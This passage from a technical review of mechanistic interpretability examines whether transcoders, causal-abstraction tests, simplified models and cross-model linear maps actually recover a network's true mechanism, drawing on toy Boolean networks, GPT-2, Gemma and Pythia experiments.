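|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

An attribution graph based on this transcoder would wrongly show each output depending on all three inputs. The error occurred only with both repetition and pressure towards sparsity, and the extra feature became more prominent as the product of the two increased. Real training data contain many repeated passages, so both conditions are common. But a language model may itself have memorised such a passage, and then a special feature for it would be correct.

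Olah found that adding a training term that compares the two networks' Jacobians largely removed the false feature. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On p, the correct table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the false feature gives ones everywhere. An exact match may not be desirable in a language model, because superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that features should not have to reproduce. Olah presents all of this as preliminary and asks readers to put little confidence in it.

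A transcoder can imitate a layer accurately even when its features only partly match the correct ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests transcoders on a transformer whose correct features are known. The transcoder's remaining error was 1 per cent, but the vectors its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. A sparse autoencoder did worse on both measures, with an error of 3.8 per cent and a similarity of 0.465.

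### Two steps turned into one

An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce each layer's output from that layer's own input, which limits how far its mechanism can depart from the original model's. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because its early features can supply the outputs of later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) shows how this freedom can lead to a mechanism that differs from the original's.

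The researchers built a network by hand that takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are zero. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer combines the results:

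i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The value i is 1 if the two bits in each pair differ, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs for which i is 1, and wrote the results of both layers at once. Ordinary transcoders were just as accurate, but in the second layer they took only e, f, g and h as input, as the real network does.

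The penalty explains why the shortcut is attractive. Take the input 1, −1, 1, −1, for which e, g and i are all 1. The table compares three ways to produce these outputs, assuming that every active feature has an activation of 1. The last column adds up the lengths of the decoder vectors, which the penalty then passes through tanh:

| Solution | Active features | Total decoder length |
|---|---|---|
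| One feature for each active neuron | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| One feature for e and g, another for i | 2 | √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41 |
| One first-layer feature for e, g and i | 1 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |

Once a feature is active, writing to another layer adds little to the length of its joined decoder vector. Activating a separate feature in that layer increases the penalty more, so training favours the solution that skips the intermediate step.

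The researchers suggest adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors across layers, which would raise the penalty for the shortcut in the table to 2.41, the same as for two separate features. When someone else tried this on a Qwen3 model, the distribution of active features across layers hardly changed. This may be partly because the tanh flattens differences between large values. Another suggestion is to let features write only to the next few layers.

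### Whether unfamiliar inputs reveal the error

A reader of the Boolean experiment asked the researchers to test inputs other than 1 and −1. This reader thinks a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, which is close to the practical standard of Sharkey and colleagues.

Such a test could find inputs where a simplified version of the lookup table differs from the original network. The simplified table's four features, ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each combination of signs, add up to exactly i on all 16 training inputs. But for a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, all four features are zero, while the original network computes e = 2 and i = 1.

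The researchers agreed that a faithful substitute should behave like the original on new data, but they considered this too weak to define faithfulness. Two networks could multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods, such as repeated addition and the method taught in school.

An intervention can reveal the difference even on a familiar input. When the input is 1, −1, 1, −1, setting e to zero after the first layer changes i from 1 to 0 in the original network. The cross-layer transcoder still predicts 1 because its feature reads only the four inputs. This test was easy because the researchers knew where e was. In a language model, they would first have to find the intermediate step that the transcoder left out.

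### Evidence from language models

The researchers then looked for signs of the same shortcut in two language models. In GPT-2 Small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Ordinary transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in the ordinary transcoders' graphs it was spread roughly evenly across layers. The Gemma comparison is less controlled because different groups had trained the two kinds of transcoder.

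They also compared explanations of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The ordinary transcoders had features that promoted present-tense verbs in lists. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in an invented licence. The researchers found no corresponding features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph suggested that the model had memorised the passage.

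The steering results are good evidence that general grammar contributes to the prediction. But nobody knows the true circuit for this sentence, and the researchers acknowledge that the ordinary transcoders could have added steps that the model doesn't use. In the abstract, they call the evidence from language models preliminary.

### Circuit tracing on a known mechanism

GPT-2 Small allows a more direct check because Hanna and others had partly reverse-engineered one of its abilities in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model favours numbers above 11. Particular MLP neurons lower the scores of years before the one in the prompt and raise those of later years. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on this model and examined the most influential features. The replacement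 model agreed with the original on 59 per cent of tokens.

The most influential features promoted larger numbers, but they only partly matched the known neurons. The one with the largest effect on the score of "18" favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the year in the prompt, so it would support 62 even when the prompt gave 1790. Another contributed only when the prompt's year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was 11. Other features had no clear counterpart in the earlier study. One promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active before the second half of phrases such as "pros and cons".

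The narrow features look like entries in a lookup table, which a sparsity penalty would encourage. However, Goodfire selected the features from the graph for 1711 alone, so features specific to the number 11 would stand out, whereas Hanna and others had combined results from many prompts. The replication shows that circuit tracing can find relevant features when the mechanism isn't known in advance, but it did not recover the mechanism as the earlier study described it.

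### Features that copy neurons

If transcoders reflect a layer's real computation, separately trained ones should find the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found that many features closely copied a single neuron of the original MLP layer in both input and output. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, such features accounted for 58 per cent of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83 per cent in the largest. They were rare in early layers.

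When training was repeated from different random weights, only the features that copied neurons reappeared consistently. They were also the only ones that passed the test Olah had proposed, which was to match the layer's Jacobian. Many of the other features were interpretable but varied between training runs, so a feature could be interpretable without being part of the original layer's mechanism.

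Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a substitute from the model's own neurons. They kept only the most active neurons for each token and trained one linear correction to the layer's output. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than those obtained with transcoders, even though its MLP outputs were less accurate. This comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because the correction was trained partly to match the model's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues, who used neurons without such a correction, had found them inferior to transcoders.

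Neurons still miss some of the detail that transcoders capture. The best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself for 76 per cent of 1,500 two-word phrases, while the best neuron almost never was. A transcoder may therefore be more useful for finding what information a layer responds to, even where the neurons are a better guide to how the layer computes its output.

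## Why matching outputs or activations does not settle the mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output accurately through steps that the layer itself does not use. The same problem can affect any explanation of one network by another, because all such explanations rely on the same inference:

1. The reference network works by mechanism M.
2. The target network matches it in certain respects, such as its outputs, features or responses to interventions.
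3. Therefore, the target network also works by M.

The conclusion also assumes that a network matching the reference network in these respects is unlikely to work in any other way, and researchers often leave this assumption unstated. The assumption is weak for outputs, because the two networks in the opening section that return the larger of two numbers agree on every possible input and still differ internally. For other kinds of match, its strength depends on how easily a network with a different mechanism could pass the same test.

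Saying that the target works by M is a claim about faithfulness, but much of the usual evidence concerns only outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call agreement in outputs alone "behavioural faithfulness" to distinguish it from faithfulness to the mechanism.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Networks that produce the same outputs on tested inputs may still differ on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, examined a favourable case, in which the simpler network is a modified copy of the target. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, to predict the right closing bracket in sequences with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models seemed to learn a procedure much like one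 that people had already devised for this task, in which the first layer computes each position's nesting depth and the second attends to the most recent unmatched bracket at the current depth.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified how the second layer's head chooses where to attend. The head compares vectors, and one common method keeps only the directions in which those vectors vary most. With four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on sequences whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions differed from it considerably. The four dimensions seem to capture coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but not the finer distinctions that the original needs for new arrangements.

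Another simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. It matched the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on more deeply nested sequences, so using it to predict the original's accuracy on those sequences would give too high an estimate. A simplified model can therefore match the original on one kind of new input but not on another.

The researchers found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The largest gaps were in tasks that depend on one precise operation. Simplifying one head that behaved like an induction head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They also used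 training data to choose which dimensions to keep, so more varied data might have reduced the gap.

### The same answers from different evidence

Two models can agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families to find out when an open model can help explain a closed one. The researchers used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they recorded a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities for the two answers. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed.

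For each pair of models, they calculated how much of the variance in one model's numbers a linear function of the other's could explain. The median was 0.72 for the answers, 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words.

Part of this difference comes from mixing questions with different answers. Suppose two models have log-odds of around 3 when the right answer is "yes" and around −3 when it is "no", with unrelated random variation of about 1 in each model. Across all questions, one model's log-odds would explain 81 per cent of the variance in the other's. Among questions with the same answer, they would explain none. Chlenski and colleagues therefore also separated the questions by their right answer:

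| Questions | Agreement on answers | Agreement on which sentences mattered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Right answer "yes" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Right answer "no" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Right answer "yes", both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Right answer "no", both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

On questions that both models answered correctly, they agreed more about which sentences mattered than about how strongly to favour the answer. The results show that a high overall correlation between answers is weak evidence of shared reasons, because it may mostly reflect that both models are usually right. This does not mean that models with the same answers usually rely on different evidence.

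Similar attention patterns were an even worse guide. The median agreement between open models' average attention was 0.90, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2 per cent of the variance in which sentences mattered to another model's answers. Deleting a sentence can show whether an answer depends on it, but not how the model gets from that sentence to the answer.

### Causal abstraction

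Interventions inside the network provide a stricter test. Causal abstraction is a formal definition of what it means for a complex network to implement a simpler model, such as an algorithm or a small network. A map τ converts the network's activations into values of the simple model's variables. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions have matching effects:

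τ(network after the intervention) = simple model after the corresponding intervention

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with four items. The network first has to determine whether items 1 and 2 are equal and whether items 3 and 4 are equal. It should output "yes" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. One possible algorithm computes the two comparisons separately and then checks whether they agree. The table shows what this algorithm predicts if a researcher takes the result for the left pair from another input:

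| Input | Left pair equal? | Right pair equal? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C | yes | no | no |
| D, E, F, F | no | yes | no |
| A, A, B, C, with the left result from D, E, F, F | no | no | yes |

If certain activations in the network hold the result for the left pair, copying them from the second input into a run on the first should change the output from "no" to "yes". Researchers call this kind of activation patching an interchange intervention, and they measure how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

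*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a simple model and a complex one under all corresponding interventions does not show where the complex model represents each of the simple model's variables. A stronger definition, constructive causal abstraction, therefore assigns each variable a separate block of the network's activations.

### Many explanations of one network

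More than one explanation can pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, such as

(x or y) and not (x and y)
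(x and not y) or (y and not x)

Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85 circuits that do this perfectly, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each. A single neuron can have several interpretations because its activation is a number, while a logical variable is only true or false. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when one is, and 2 when both are. If activations above 0.2 count as true, the neuron computes OR, but if only those above 1 count, it computes AND.

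They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number.

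Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, so they searched its last few layers, which had three neurons each and a single output, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any of these can complete a valid circuit for the earlier layers, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

These counts include some explanations that differ only slightly, because the same algorithm placed in different neurons counts as a different explanation, and a circuit can include neurons it does not need. The XOR task also rules out few candidates, since it has only four inputs, apart from the noise added in training. The finding that two different algorithms passed the same intervention test is harder to dismiss, because their computational steps differ.

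### Maps that can align almost anything

In larger networks, the information about one variable is usually spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore re-encode a layer's activations with a reversible function φ, called an alignment map. They assign some of the resulting numbers to each variable of the algorithm, swap those numbers between two runs, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. φ is often a rotation, which assumes that the network represents each variable along particular directions. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation, and Sutter and colleagues examined what happens when it can be any reversible function.

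They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
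- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use only values real inputs can produce. It holds, roughly, because the map φ can itself perform the algorithm's computations. Each input has its own activations, which are therefore enough to determine the input, so φ can compute the variable the algorithm needs and store it in the assigned place. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can turn the new combination of numbers into activations that make the rest of the network give the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

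The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that researchers could find it, so they also trained maps in experiments. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm determines the order of the names and uses that order to choose the right name. The target networks were Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

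With flexible nonlinear maps, the algorithm aligned almost perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size. It also aligned, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map gave near-perfect alignment throughout training.

These results are strong evidence that a high score can come from the map rather than the network, since a network with random weights has not learned any algorithm. But flexible maps did not make every algorithm fit. In the task with four items, an algorithm that copies the first item and then calculates the answer stayed at about 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

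### Restricting the maps

One possible response is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps on the 410-million-parameter model, the match improved during training roughly as the model's accuracy did, which we would expect if the maps detected something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have partly learned the task themselves.

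Allowing only linear maps could also miss mechanisms that use nonlinear representations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers have found such mechanisms in small recurrent networks, but its authors knew of no causal variable represented nonlinearly in a pretrained language model.

Linear maps are not completely safe either. In 2023, Makelov and others argued that patching a direction can activate a dormant pathway, one that the network does not normally use. Suppose a layer has two numbers, a and b. The number a is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", but nothing later in the network reads it. The number b is always 0, but the output depends on it. A researcher now patches the direction halfway between the two, copying its value from a "yes" run into a "no" run:

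| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| "No" run | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes" run | 1 | 0 |
| "No" run after the patch | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The patch changes b, which changes the output, so this direction appears to carry the answer. But b never changes in normal runs, so the network must get the answer some other way.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov's definition. They attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov and others trained and evaluated their maps. But *Parasite Features* (2026) reports theoretical and experimental evidence that some linear maps can link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular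 or plural. Rotations were less prone to this error than more flexible linear maps, but they failed on tasks that needed that flexibility.

### Testing new inputs and individual steps

A map that works only by memorising its training examples should fail on sufficiently different ones. Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names, and the match was poor when they tested it on sentences with other names. But the new inputs have to differ in the right way, because the same kind of map had worked well on new sentences with familiar names, including in untrained models.

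Researchers can also compare individual steps as well as outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that interchange interventions normally check only the final output and not whether the internal representations agree. They divide both the network and its proposed explanation into the same number of steps and set four requirements, each of which must hold for all but a small share of inputs:

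| | One step at a time | All steps up to a given point |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate results | The step gives the same result in both | The steps together give the same result in both |
| Replacement | Putting the explanation's step into the network leaves the output unchanged | Putting all these steps into the network leaves the output unchanged |

The last column is needed because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is right on 95 per cent of inputs, in the worst case the whole sequence is right on only half. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the evidence for the circular mechanism in Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network resembles the single-step requirements but does not test the accumulated steps. In their own study, they report that the explanation for that network meets all four requirements.

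Researchers still have to choose how to translate activations into the explanation's variables, so an overly flexible translation could cause the same problem as a flexible alignment map. Palumbo and colleagues consider the four requirements necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not always need a unique explanation. If several explanations predict a network's behaviour and let people control it, any of them may be good enough for practical purposes. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

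The comparison works best when the explanations agree about every input and intervention that matters. If two explanations agree only on the inputs tested so far, they may predict different failures elsewhere, so the choice between them has practical consequences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a stricter view, arguing that each network has one ideal explanation that others can match more or less closely. Méloux and colleagues argue that choosing the simplest explanation would not settle the matter, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

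### Networks compiled from known programs

It is easier to tell whether a method finds the right mechanism if researchers have chosen the mechanism themselves. The Tracr compiler, mentioned in the opening section, turns a program into the weights of a transformer. For instance, a program might calculate what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. One dimension of the residual stream holds a 1 at every x and a 0 elsewhere. An attention head attends equally to all positions so far and writes the average to another dimension:

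| Token | x | a | x | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an x? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

A method for finding circuits should identify this head and these two dimensions. If it reports something else, the method is wrong, because the right answer is known. This is how the hand-built Boolean network in the previous section exposed the shortcut in cross-layer transcoders.

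A method's success on a compiled network is less informative than its failure. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions, so there is no superposition, and most of the weights are zero. Trained networks may also contain backup heads and leftovers from mechanisms they used earlier in training, which a programmer would have no reason to include. A method that only traces nonzero weights could work perfectly on the compiled network and fail on a trained one.

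InterpBench is a 2024 collection of test networks whose weights resemble those of ordinary networks more closely than compiled weights do. It assigns each step of a chosen algorithm to specific units before training. It then uses gradient descent to train the network to respond to interchange interventions as the algorithm predicts, while preventing units outside the chosen circuit from affecting the output. Because the location of each step is fixed beforehand, a flexible map can't create the match afterwards. However, the training imposes the mechanism, so these networks cannot show which mechanism ordinary training would have produced.

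### Carrying tools from one model to another

Some correspondences between separately trained models are not just a product of flexible maps. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools built from one language model's activations worked in another. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs.

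For each pair, they ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's residual stream to the other's. They then used this map to carry over three tools:

- A refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests.
- A correctness direction, which ranks possible answers to a question.
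- A sentiment probe, which distinguishes positive from negative film reviews.

Recovery is the carried tool's effect divided by the effect of the target's own tool. If the target's own direction raises the refusal rate on harmless requests from 0 to 80 per cent and the carried one raises it to 40 per cent, recovery is 50 per cent. The table shows average recovery for refusal and for the correctness direction on two question sets, and the accuracy of the sentiment probe. For refusal, the researchers used 100 pairs because one model rarely refused even harmful requests. For ARC, they left out two target models whose own directions did not work well enough.

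| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Correctness, ARC | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 77% | 16% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts like those the tool works on | 102% | 98% | 88% | 89.6% |
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | 15% | −66% | 57.5% |
| None (random direction in the target) | 1% | −6% | −150% | 52.2% |

The target's own sentiment probe was 89.5 per cent accurate. Negative recovery means the tool ranked answers worse than the model did without it.

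The researchers attribute the differences to how well the prompts cover the tool's direction. They fitted the maps by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. In one dimension, if v is the total squared variation of the activations along a direction and λ is the penalty, the map keeps a fraction v/(v + λ) of that direction. When v is 9 and λ is 1, it keeps 90 per cent. If the activations do not vary along the direction, it keeps nothing, even if the two models correspond perfectly there. Maps that covered at least 95 per cent of the refusal direction had an average recovery of 99 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for maps that covered less than 80 per cent. A failed transfer is therefore poor evidence that two models differ unless researchers also check the data they used to fit the map.

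These maps are much more restricted than the ones that aligned an algorithm with untrained networks. They are linear, and the researchers fitted them only to reproduce activations, not to make the tools work. The random controls also rule out the possibility that any large change to the activations would cause refusals.

The recovery of 102 per cent is weaker evidence of shared structure than it looks, because its map was fitted on both harmful and harmless requests. Such a map would probably carry the difference between their averages from one model to the other even if the models had little else in common. Armstrong and colleagues also used the same 16 prompts of each kind to build a refusal direction directly in the target, which recovered 97 per cent. The 54 per cent from ordinary questions is better evidence, because no one had selected those prompts to separate harmful from harmless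 requests.

Armstrong and colleagues showed that different models can represent refusal, correctness and sentiment along corresponding directions, but they did not test whether circuits also carry over from one model to another. Two models could still compute these properties in different ways, much as the Clock and Pizza algorithms both place numbers on circles but add them differently.
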